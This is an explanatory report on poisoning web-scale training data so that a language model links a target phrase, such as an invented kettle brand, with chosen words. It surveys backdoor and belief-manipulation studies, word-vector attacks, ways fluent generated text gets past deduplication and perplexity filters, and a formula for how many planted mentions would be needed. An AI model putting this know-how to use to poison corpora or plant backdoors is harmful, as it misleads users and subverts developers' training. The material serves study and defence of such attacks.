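# Poisoning web-scale training data with generated text to shift what a language model associates with a phrase

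## What is planted text, and what does it mean to shift an association?

Data poisoning means adding material to a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model behaves in a way that suits whoever added it. A language model's training data, called its training corpus, is text, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish. Planted text is text that someone publishes or inserts so that a model will train on it and change. The planter often targets a single name or phrase, called the target phrase. For example, an agent for a kettle maker might publish thousands of passages that put the brand's name beside words like "reliable", hoping that future models will connect the two. Whether this is likely to work depends first on what a model learns from a sentence.

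### How a model learns from text

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training compares this forecast with the token that did come next, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behaviour) so that this token would get a higher probability another time. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

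$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training lowers the average of $-\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the corpus. This quantity does not depend on whether a sentence is true, who wrote it, or why. Each sentence that praises a kettle by name slightly raises the probability of praise after that name.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, usually by training it to imitate good example answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that developers often check post-training data by hand, while pretraining corpora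 are too big for anyone to verify. Planted web text is therefore most likely to escape notice in pretraining.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed before post-training. The first used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and the second used 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle.

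Most of those trillions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About once a month, Common Crawl runs a crawler, a program that visits pages and stores copies of them. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. The June archive drew on 40.8 million hosts and included 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Many new pages therefore get in, but Common Crawl describes each monthly archive as a sample of the web, so someone who puts up a page can't count on its being included.

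A corpus builder then discards most of the archive. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 of these archives, which held 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the readable text and removed spam, non-English pages and badly repetitive text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Much of this reduction came from pages that appeared in several crawls, so these figures don't give the odds that a new page will be kept. After they sorted the documents by topic and quality, Common Crawl pages made up 76.1% of the tokens in the pretraining mix, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04%.

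### An association is a difference in probability

Everyday talk of what a model "associates" with a name is too loose to measure. A usable definition takes a sentence with a gap in it, $s(\cdot)$, and fills the gap first with the target phrase $t$ and then with a comparison phrase $c$ of the same kind. The association between the target phrase and a word $w$ is the difference in the probability that the model gives to $w$ as the continuation:

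$$A(w)=P(w\mid s(t))-P(w\mid s(c))$$

Planted text has shifted the association if $A(w)$ differs from its value in a clean baseline, a model of the same size trained the same way but without the planted text.

This example uses two invented kettle brands, Tarnwick and Oskell, and considers how likely a language model is to continue "The Tarnwick kettle is very" with "reliable". All the probabilities in the table are also invented.

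| Model | "reliable" after Tarnwick | "reliable" after Oskell | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Trained with planted praise of Tarnwick | 0.12 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Trained with praise of kettles in general | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In the second row, the association has shifted by 0.08. The last row shows why a comparison phrase is needed. "Reliable" has also become three times as likely after Tarnwick there, but this isn't specific to the name, because the model has become more likely to praise any kettle. For rare words, the ratio of the two probabilities is often more informative than the difference, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is tenfold but a difference of only 0.0009.

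A shift like this doesn't always change what a user reads. If the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, "reliable" will now appear about twelve times in a hundred instead of four. If it always picks the most probable word, and that word is still "popular", the user sees no difference.

The same idea extends to whole claims, because the probability of a claim is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the probability of "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" with that of the same sentence with the names swapped, and counted a success when the version favouring the target was more probable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scored their models in much the same way, on sentence pairs kept out of training. Counting successes shows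 the direction of a preference but not its size. The count must also be compared with a clean baseline, since a model that already favoured HP would score well without any poisoning.

### Backdoors, general damage and shifted associations

People poison models for different purposes. One is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), the earliest attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers. Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors, which made a model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or comply with harmful requests. In 2025 Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, needed only 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor.

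Other attackers want a model to work badly overall. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this availability poisoning. It finds this kind of attack in the oldest cases, including a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms. Another early attack fed a spam filter junk mail full of words from legitimate mail, until the filter began to block legitimate mail too. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal such broad damage.

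The kettle maker's agent instead wants the model to keep working well for everyone but say kinder things about one kettle. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation, and it was the only one of their four attacks without a trigger. It needs none because people who want to know about HP printers already type "HP" in their prompts. A backdoor has no effect until somebody gets the secret string into a prompt, whereas a shifted association can affect anyone who raises the subject. The shift is harder to conceal than a backdoor because anyone who tests the phrase can see the effect without knowing a secret, though few testers will think to test one kettle brand.

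Each sentence of the planted text can also look ordinary, because an association is a statistic over many passages. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, each document began as normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, which any reader would notice. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short texts for each of three pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The texts for each pair all favoured the same company, but for varying reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. Any one of them could be someone's honest opinion. The collection may mislead only through its size, which suggests that many people hold an opinion that one person wrote down many times.

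Planted text is hard to define by its content, because an enthusiast's forum posts and a paid campaign may contain the same sentences and have the same effect on a model. They differ in the purpose of whoever published them, which a corpus does not record.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Graf and colleagues describe a realistic attacker who can read and publish on the web like anyone else, and can run the filtering tools that some developers release. This attacker cannot see or edit the corpus, has no access to the training code or the model's parameters, and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. A planted passage therefore has only some chance of influencing the model. To do so, it must get onto a page, be kept by both the crawler and the text extractor, and pass the developer's filters.

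Most experiments give the attacker more control than this. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could insert any documents into the corpus, up to a fixed share of it, but could not control their order or post-training. This assumption is sensible for studying what planted text does once a model trains on it. However, it leaves open how the text got into the corpus, so success in such an experiment does not show that the attack would work on the open web.

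*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) observes that people who want to bias a model can now use language models to write the poisoned text in bulk and with little effort. Troll farms already produced false content in large amounts, but they had to pay people to write it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, reports that generated misinformation can resemble human writing and that its makers can adapt it to different topics, events, languages and local contexts. This variety matters because corpus builders delete copies. In the Olmo corpus, exact copies alone were 67% of the web documents that had passed the first filters, so a thousand postings of one paragraph may count for little more than a single posting.

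If a planter publishes $N$ passages and each has a probability $p$ of reaching the corpus, about $Np$ of them will arrive. Generating the passages with a model makes it easy to raise $N$ but does little for $p$, except where variety keeps passages from being near-copies of one another. Anthropic thinks attackers were never limited mainly by how many examples they could insert, because the hard part is getting control of data that a developer will actually use, and anyone sure of a single page could always make it longer. The experiments support this to some extent, since Graf and colleagues could write their texts by hand. Volume should matter more for a phrase that the web already mentions millions of times, because a few hundred new passages would be a tiny fraction of those mentions.

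### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Roei Schuster and others, who added text to the corpus and so changed the meanings of words in word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier systems used to represent words. The paper also mentions crude attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after 16 hours because users had drawn it into posting abuse.

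Wallace and colleagues wanted to attach a sentiment to a natural phrase, "James Bond: No Time to Die". They called the phrase a trigger, but it is a target phrase in this report's sense because any film reviewer might type it. They first attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They added up to 50 examples to its 67,439 training examples, then tested it on 100 negative sentences about the film. When they added 50 rude sentences about the film, each labelled "positive", the classifier labelled every test sentence positive. Its accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

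The paper's main contribution was a way to hide the examples. Wallace and colleagues started with sentences that contained the phrase and replaced tokens one at a time until none of the phrase's tokens remained. They chose each replacement by estimating how training on the altered sentence would change the model's later errors on the phrase. The results read like "J flows brilliant is great", and a search for "James Bond" would not find them, but 50 of them switched the model's label to positive on 49% of the test sentences. The method also worked, though more weakly, on a small language model trained on about 50,000 Reddit comments. With 150 hidden examples, nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative.

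Finding the hidden examples was laborious. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training examples by how improbable they were under a language model, and the top 622 included 18 of the 50 hidden ones. Ranking by similarity to the misclassified sentences worked better, but finding 42 required inspecting 1,555 examples.

The paper's hidden examples are perhaps less relevant to web-scale poisoning than its plain sentences. Computing the hidden examples requires models similar to the victim's, and the resulting text is broken English. The plain sentences, which the paper treats only as an upper bound, are much closer to what a person could post online, and they worked better on the classifier. However, the paper studies both kinds with small datasets in the last stage of training, which is very different from training on trillions of tokens of web text.

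Public warnings came a few years later, once chatbots had a mass audience. vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data* pointed out that planting data requires only posting it on the public internet, not a break-in. The post predicted a new kind of spam, written to manipulate models. A small demonstration in the post added 100 copies of one exchange, recommending a fictional hacking app, to about 50,000 examples used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small early model. The model then recommended the app for hacking wifi, and also for robbing a shop and getting a flight to New York. This broad effect is closer to the last row of the kettle table than to a shift tied to one phrase.

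*The poisoning of ChatGPT*, by Baldur Bjarnason on softwarecrisis.dev, argues that people who manipulate search rankings for a living have a motive to poison language models. Bjarnason noted that they already produce spam pages in bulk, and he thought a few hundred pages, or even a few dozen, might be enough to capture a keyword in a model. He added that OpenAI's secrecy about its data left outsiders unable to tell whether this had already happened. Bruce Schneier shared the argument on his security blog in May 2023, in *On the Poisoning of LLMs*. Bjarnason had no example of a poisoned product, and he guessed the number of pages from research on other kinds of models and other stages of training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published what they describe as the first experiments to test whether poisoning during pretraining can compromise a language model.

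## How do co-occurrence counts fix a word's learned meaning?

Nobody can yet calculate in advance what a thousand planted passages will do to a chatbot, because the effect passes through billions of parameters. For an older and much simpler kind of model, the calculation is possible. Before today's language models, software represented each word by a word vector, a list of numbers learned from text. These vectors depend on the corpus almost wholly through counts of which words occur near which others. In *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), Roei Schuster and colleagues used that dependence in reverse: they chose what a word should mean, then worked out what text would give it that meaning. (The title refers to the Lewis Carroll character who makes words mean whatever he likes.)

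### Word vectors and the co-occurrence matrix

A word vector usually has a few hundred numbers, and each word in the vocabulary has its own. Programs judge how alike two words are by the angle between their vectors, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The dot product $u\cdot v$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The words with the highest cosine similarity to a given word are its nearest neighbours, and in well-trained vectors these are mostly words of similar meaning. In this setting, a word's "learned meaning" is its position among its neighbours.

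Those positions come from counting how often words appear near each other. The counts are stored in a table called the co-occurrence matrix. Each time a word $c$ falls within a window of a few words on either side of a word $w$, the count in row $w$ and column $c$ goes up by one. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg used the English Wikipedia, which then had 77.5 million sentences and 1.5 billion tokens. They set the window to two words on each side and ignored every word that occurred fewer than 100 times. That left 189,533 words, and so a matrix of about 36 billion cells, most of them empty.

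Schuster and colleagues attacked two popular ways of turning such counts into vectors. The first is GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), which fits vectors directly to the co-occurrence matrix. Its standard example compares the words found near "ice" with those found near "steam". "Solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is about 12 times as probable near "steam". "Water" and "fashion" are about equally probable near both, so they do little to distinguish the two. The comparison has the same purpose as the Oskell column in the table of kettle brands.

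The second method, the skip-gram version of word2vec, never builds the matrix. It reads the corpus one pair of nearby words at a time and learns to tell real pairs from random ones. It became popular before Levy and Goldberg worked out exactly what it computed. Their result makes the link from counts to vectors explicit.

### From counts to vectors

Skip-gram training gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the middle word of the window ($\vec w$) and one for when it is a context word ($\vec c$). The model computes the probability that a word $w$ and a context word $c$ are a real pair from the corpus as $\sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each time $w$ and $c$ occur together, training increases $\vec w\cdot\vec c$. It also draws $k$ random context words and decreases their dot products with $\vec w$.

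Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times that the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the number of pairs in which each word occurs, and $|D|$ for the number of pairs altogether. The pair gets $\#(w,c)$ pushes up and, on average, $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ pushes down. The pushes up weaken as the dot product $x$ grows and the pushes down strengthen, so that they balance when

$$\#(w,c)\;\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\;\sigma(x)$$

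Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^{x}$, the balance point is

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words occur together and how often they would in a randomly shuffled corpus. A PMI of 0 means that they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. The second term lowers the value for every pair by the same amount, so it makes no difference to someone planting text. GloVe fits its vectors to the logarithm of the count and learns a separate correction for how common each word is, which has nearly the same effect.

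The formula is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell of the matrix independently. Levy and Goldberg found that with $k=5$, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39.3% when they had 100 dimensions and by 7.1% when they had 1,000. When the vectors are too short to fit every cell, training fits common pairs better than rare ones because common pairs contribute more to the objective.

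An invented example shows what the formula implies for planted text. Suppose a corpus yields ten million pairs, and "reliable" is the context word in 10,000 of them. The brand name "Tarnwick" occurs in 1,000 pairs and the ordinary word "kettle" in 100,000. At first, each occurs with "reliable" as often as chance predicts, which is once for "Tarnwick" and 100 times for "kettle". The table gives the PMI, in natural logarithms, after someone adds pairs of each word with "reliable" and no other pairs.

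| Added pairs with "reliable" | PMI of "Tarnwick" and "reliable" | PMI of "kettle" and "reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 2.29 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 4.50 | 0.68 |
| 999 | 6.12 | 2.29 |

The first nine additions move "Tarnwick" by 2.29, the next ninety by 2.21, and the nine hundred after that by only 1.62, because the change in the logarithm depends on the factor by which a count grows. For the same reason, "kettle", which began with about a hundred times as many pairs, needs 999 additions to reach the value that "Tarnwick" reached with nine.

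A word can't appear with "reliable" more often than it appears at all, so its PMI with "reliable" can never exceed $\log(|D|/\#(c))$, here about 6.9. After 999 additions, "Tarnwick" occurs about twice as often as before, so its PMI with every other context word falls by about 0.69, the logarithm of 2. If people had complained online that Tarnwick kettles leak, the planted praise would have weakened the association between "Tarnwick" and "leak" without mentioning leaks.

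An invented word is the extreme case because all its counts come from the planted text. In theory, a single pair would give it the maximum association, but vocabularies leave out very rare words (Levy and Goldberg's cut-off was 100 occurrences), so a word that occurs once has no vector. Training also gives little weight to rare pairs. The easiest word to shift is therefore probably one that is uncommon on the web but that the planted text makes just common enough to learn.

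### Words that keep the same company

PMI measures first-order proximity, the tendency of two words to occur together. Yet many words whose vectors are close together rarely occur together. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "horrible" and "terrible", which have similar vectors even though one ranks only 3,675th on the other's list when words are ordered by mutual information. Writers seldom need both words in one phrase, but they use either one before the same nouns, such as "accident", "mistake" and "weather". This is second-order proximity, the tendency of two words to occur with the same other words.

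In terms of the matrix, first-order proximity is the value of one cell, and second-order proximity is the similarity between two whole rows. Here are two rows of an invented matrix, with raw counts instead of PMI to keep the arithmetic short:

| | "boils" | "spout" | "reliable" | "leaks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Oskell | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The cosine similarity of the two rows is 25/34, or 0.74. If someone publishes text that puts "Tarnwick" beside "reliable" three times, the first row becomes (4, 3, 3, 3) and the similarity rises to 0.89. No sentence mentions both brands, so searching the corpus for the two names side by side would not reveal why their similarity rose.

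Words can keep their learned arrangement even when the counts of how often they occur with each other are removed. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed this with the names of the months in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In vectors trained on ordinary text, the months lie on a circle in calendar order, because months that are close in the year occur together more often. The researchers took the co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words of the English Wikipedia and removed the counts for every pair of months (they excluded "May", which is also a verb). Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order. The circle survived because thousands of other words are seasonal, and together they determine each month's position. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs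 more with "August".

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that well-known analogies, such as the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen", also persist when all the word pairs in the analogy are missing from the corpus. Karkada and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. If enough words share an underlying property such as season, that property dominates the main directions of the matrix, and changing a fixed number of cells barely disturbs those directions.

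Planted text can shift the learned meaning of a new word more easily than that of an established one. A few altered counts will not change what a model associates with "December", because the word already co-occurs with a great many seasonal words, but they could change what it associates with a kettle brand that appeared last month and has no such history.

### Working backwards from a meaning to a text

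Schuster and colleagues' attack aims to move one word, the target phrase, close to another, the desired neighbour. (The paper calls these the "source" and the "target" respectively, so its "target" is the word that stays put.) The researchers derived an expression that uses only counts from the corpus as a proxy for the similarity between two word vectors, accounting for both first-order and second-order proximity. With it they could calculate which extra counts in the moved word's row would bring it close enough to the desired neighbour, and how much text they would need to add.

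They then turned these extra counts into short sequences of words, each containing the word they wanted to move alongside suitable other words, and added the sequences to the corpus. Finally, they trained new vectors on the enlarged corpus and checked where the word's vector ended up. This last step was the real test because the expression is only an approximation, for reasons Levy and Goldberg's figures show, and training might not have moved the word as the counts predicted.

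The main experiment used 100 pairs of words and all of Wikipedia, and allowed at most 1,250 additions. The attack aimed to move the first word in each pair closer to the second. In GloVe's ranking of words by closeness to the second word, the first word's median rank was about 192,000th before the attack, so the two words were typically unrelated, and 2nd afterwards. With skip-gram word2vec, the median rank went from about 183,000th to 37th.

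The Wikipedia corpus that Levy and Goldberg used has 77.5 million sentences, so 1,250 additions come to only about one for every 62,000 sentences. But the formula does not include the additions' share of the whole corpus. Their effect depends on how they compare with the counts that the moved word already has.

The difference between 2nd and 37th place may matter in use, since a program that consults only the ten nearest neighbours of a word would never see the one in 37th place. (Neighbour rank is one measure of success among several, and it fits word vectors better than it fits chatbots.) Part of the difference probably comes from what each method does with its two vectors per word. Users of word2vec normally keep $\vec w$ and throw $\vec c$ away, whereas GloVe adds them together. For two words $a$ and $b$, the dot product of the sums is

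$$(\vec w_a+\vec c_a)\cdot(\vec w_b+\vec c_b)=\vec w_a\cdot\vec c_b+\vec c_a\cdot\vec w_b+\vec w_a\cdot\vec w_b+\vec c_a\cdot\vec c_b$$

The first two terms on the right measure how often the two words occur together, and the last two measure how similar their surrounding words are. With GloVe, someone planting text can therefore strengthen the association directly by putting the two words side by side. With word2vec, only the similarity of their surrounding words counts, and changing the words that typically surround a word takes more text than raising a single count.

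An attacker on the open web usually can't see the whole corpus. Schuster and colleagues tested this case by working out their additions from a 10% sample of Wikipedia, and the attack was almost as successful. This is probably because $\#(w,c)$, $|D|$, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ all shrink by about the same factor in a random tenth of a corpus, and the factors cancel in the PMI formula. Only rare pairs are estimated poorly, since a pair that occurs five times in the full corpus may be missing from the sample. Keeping a corpus secret is therefore a weak protection if its makers drew it from public text.

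### Effects on programs that use the vectors

Changing a word's rank in a list of neighbours does harm only if a program relies on that list. Developers of such programs usually downloaded vectors that others had trained on Wikipedia, Twitter or news text instead of training their own. An attacker who changed the vectors could therefore affect programs whose own training data was clean. Schuster and colleagues demonstrated this with three kinds of program.

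One attack targeted a search engine for résumés. Search engines often add the nearest neighbours of the query's words to the query, so that a search for "lawyer" also finds "attorney". If an attacker has made another word a near neighbour of a skill that recruiters look for, the search will also bring up résumés that contain that word. The researchers also attacked named-entity recognition, which marks the names of people, companies and places in a text, and made the program more or less likely to recognise chosen names. In translation, they got newly invented words translated as a word of their choice, whichever language the program translated into.

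To hide a name in the attack on named-entity recognition, an attacker has to move it away from one group of words and towards another, rather than towards a single word. The same method can do this with several words to approach and several to avoid. A kettle maker would probably want this version too, since being close to names that people trust helps a brand much more than being the closest neighbour of the word "reliable".

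### Filtering out improbable sentences

The added sequences were made of words chosen for their counts, and they didn't read like English. An obvious defence is to score every sentence in the corpus with a language model and remove those with too low a probability. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average $-\log P$ per token, which is the quantity that training a language model reduces. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Word salad has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

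Schuster and colleagues got past this defence with additions that a language model scored as plausible but that still shifted the words' learned meanings. A defender can lower the threshold, but ordinary web text is full of tables, lists of names and half-sentences that also score badly, so a strict filter discards a lot of genuine text too. Wallace and colleagues found the same overlap in their data, where the hidden examples did not all rank among the least probable text, even though they were in broken English.

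The failure matters more now than it did in 2020, when an attacker had to work to produce text that was both useful for the attack and probable under a language model. Text generated by a language model is already probable, because the model picks likely tokens. A perplexity filter can still remove gibberish, including the random tokens in Anthropic's backdoor documents, but it would not remove a thousand fluent paragraphs praising a kettle. Those paragraphs add the same co-occurrence counts as clumsy ones would.

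### Models that read the whole sentence

In word2vec and GloVe, a word has the same vector in every context. A modern language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token, but each layer then revises it through attention, which mixes in information from the tokens before it. "May" in a sentence about spring therefore gets a different representation from "may" in a sentence about permission. This makes it reasonable to doubt whether anything learned from co-occurrence counts applies to modern models.

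Karkada and colleagues found that large language models represent the months in a circle and the American states in patterns that follow the map, and both match what their theory derives from co-occurrence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the argument to categories. It uses WordNet, a database that files words under broader ones (such as "dog" under "animal"), and finds that words close together in this tree co-occur more than chance predicts, while distant words co-occur about as often as chance predicts. The paper traces the arrangement of such concepts in language models to that pattern. This work explains where a model's associations come from, but none of it planted any text, so it leaves open how easily someone could change a particular association that way.

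Models depend most on averages early in training. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced a language model's attention with its average over a corpus, so that how much one token drew on another no longer depended on the rest of the sentence. They tested this on three models from Pythia, an open family made for studying training (160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters). Early in training, the models predicted real text just as well with the replacement. Later, it made their predictions worse, increasingly so as they came to rely on the particular context. Co-occurrence counts alone predicted a token's average representation less well than the model's own average attention did. Adler and colleagues describe a finished model's representation of a token as two parts, an average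 over the corpus and a contribution from the current context. It seems reasonable to expect planted text to act mainly on the average, and a detailed prompt to be able to outweigh its effect.

Co-occurrence counts also differ from language models in how they treat word order. A count is the same in both directions, so "Tarnwick" is as close to "reliable" as "reliable" is to "Tarnwick". Language models predict from left to right, and the associations they learn are less symmetric. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that they recognise a fact more readily when its subject is mentioned often and its object rarely than when the same fact is reversed. Word vectors cannot show this effect of frequency.

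A model that has picked up a co-occurrence may not have learned a claim. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented countries and capital cities and made each capital famous for a real animal, so that no model could already know the facts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 and Gemma models on plain statements of these facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each in ten different wordings. The models then gave Copperton a much higher probability than other cities, but they gave it almost as high a probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered every simple question correctly, but scored only 58.2% when it had to pick the answer from a list and 38.8% when it had to combine two facts. Training on passages that conveyed the same facts indirectly, without the co-occurrence, raised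 these scores to 98.8% and 92.5%.

This result comes from fine-tuning on a few invented facts, and pretraining on a varied corpus may well teach more. Still, it suggests that large models, like word vectors, learn shallow associations, which are enough to complete a sentence but often fail when the model has to reason. Planted praise could then make "reliable" a more likely word after "Tarnwick" without making the model choose the Tarnwick kettle in a careful comparison. A sentence denying that Tarnwick kettles leak also adds to the co-occurrence count for "Tarnwick" and "leak", so a company that published thousands of such denials might strengthen the association it wanted to remove.

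## How do counts and context shape what a large language model associates with a phrase?

Large language models keep no table of counts, but training pushes them towards the frequencies that such a table would record. Suppose that many passages in a corpus mention a kettle brand in much the same context, and that a fraction $f$ of them go on to call it reliable. If the model gives that claim probability $P$, its average loss at that point is

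$$L(P)=-f\log P-(1-f)\log(1-P)$$

This curve is lowest at $P=f$. If a model gives the claim a probability above or below its frequency in the corpus, the loss is higher, and further training moves the probability back towards $f$.

### The mention-share rule

The result gives a rough rule for how much planted text a change would take. Let $n$ be the number of clean mentions of the target phrase, and $p$ the fraction of them that carry the claim. If someone adds $m$ planted mentions that all carry it, the fraction becomes

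$$q=\frac{pn+m}{n+m}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad m=\frac{n(q-p)}{1-q}$$

If 2% of the clean mentions carry the claim and the planter wants half of all mentions to carry it, the planter needs to add $m=0.96n$ mentions, or nearly one for every existing mention. The table gives the number of planted mentions needed for a little-known name and a famous one, both starting from 2%.

| Fraction wanted ($q$) | Name with 1,000 clean mentions | Name with 1,000,000 clean mentions |
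|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 88,889 |
| 50% | 960 | 960,000 |
| 90% | 8,800 | 8,800,000 |

The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. A trillion extra tokens about other subjects make no difference, because they don't compete to follow the phrase. (A larger corpus usually contains more mentions of the phrase too, and that does raise $n$.)

The rule assumes that every mention counts equally, that the model has learned from all of them, that users ask about the phrase in the contexts where the mentions occur, and that true and false claims have the same effect. Real models follow the last assumption surprisingly closely but depart from the others in ways that matter a good deal to someone planting text.

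### Truth gets little extra weight

*TruthfulQA* (2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely. It argues that making models larger will not by itself remove these falsehoods.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems to test whether a true claim has any advantage over an equally frequent false one. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, almost exactly its frequency. Models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on a larger corpus of the same kind, stayed within a percentage point of 50%. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter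 model gave the correct solution somewhat more, 59.0%. The correct solution also received more probability than the wrong one under one consistent rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

The model then favored the more frequent rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of test pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Krestnikov found no sign of a preference for truth in ordinary prose either. He replaced names consistently in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture preferred the genuine paragraph in slightly under half of the comparisons.

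Apart from being false, random errors are at a disadvantage because they are spread across many different answers. If half the texts give the right answer and the other half are divided evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 5% of the texts, and a model that copies frequencies will usually answer correctly. A campaign that makes one claim in many wordings should therefore have more effect than one that makes many different claims. Ordinary mistakes on the web mostly disagree with one another, so they are a poor guide to what a coordinated campaign could do.

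### Recall needs enough documents

A model whose training data includes only ten passages about a brand-new name usually can't answer a question about it, even if all ten make the same claim. By the rule, the name should be easy to define, because the fraction of passages making that claim is 100%.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall depends on the number of relevant training documents. They took trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the documents in several training corpora that mention both the subject and the answer (Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

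Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models did worse on questions with few relevant documents simply because those questions were harder. People who could read the background text did best on those questions. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused the recall.

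The counts overstate how often a corpus states a fact. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Counts of the subject alone predicted accuracy less well, and for pairs that occurred together fewer than five times, they didn't predict it at all. Someone planting text therefore gains little from mentioning a brand often if the mentions leave out the claim.

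Later studies followed models through training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the link between a fact's frequency and its recall appears early, strengthens over time and holds in every language tested. *LMEnt* (2025), which tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, found exceptions. The model learned some facts mentioned ten times or fewer and forgot some mentioned more than a thousand times.

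### Forgetting between mentions

A fact can be in the corpus and still be missing from the finished model because training on other text gradually erases it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this by resuming the pretraining of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo family, and inserting passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, once every hundred steps, either as exact copies or in new wording each time. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of phrases that tested the invented facts.

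Each exposure produced an immediate rise, followed by a decline that left part of the gain in place. The next exposure added to what remained. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that survives $t$ steps after the last exposure, then roughly

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx-a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ is the rate of forgetting. The model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as it does between steps 10 and 100. If the next mention comes only after the whole gain has gone, nothing accumulates, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold, and suggest that rare facts fall on the wrong side of it.

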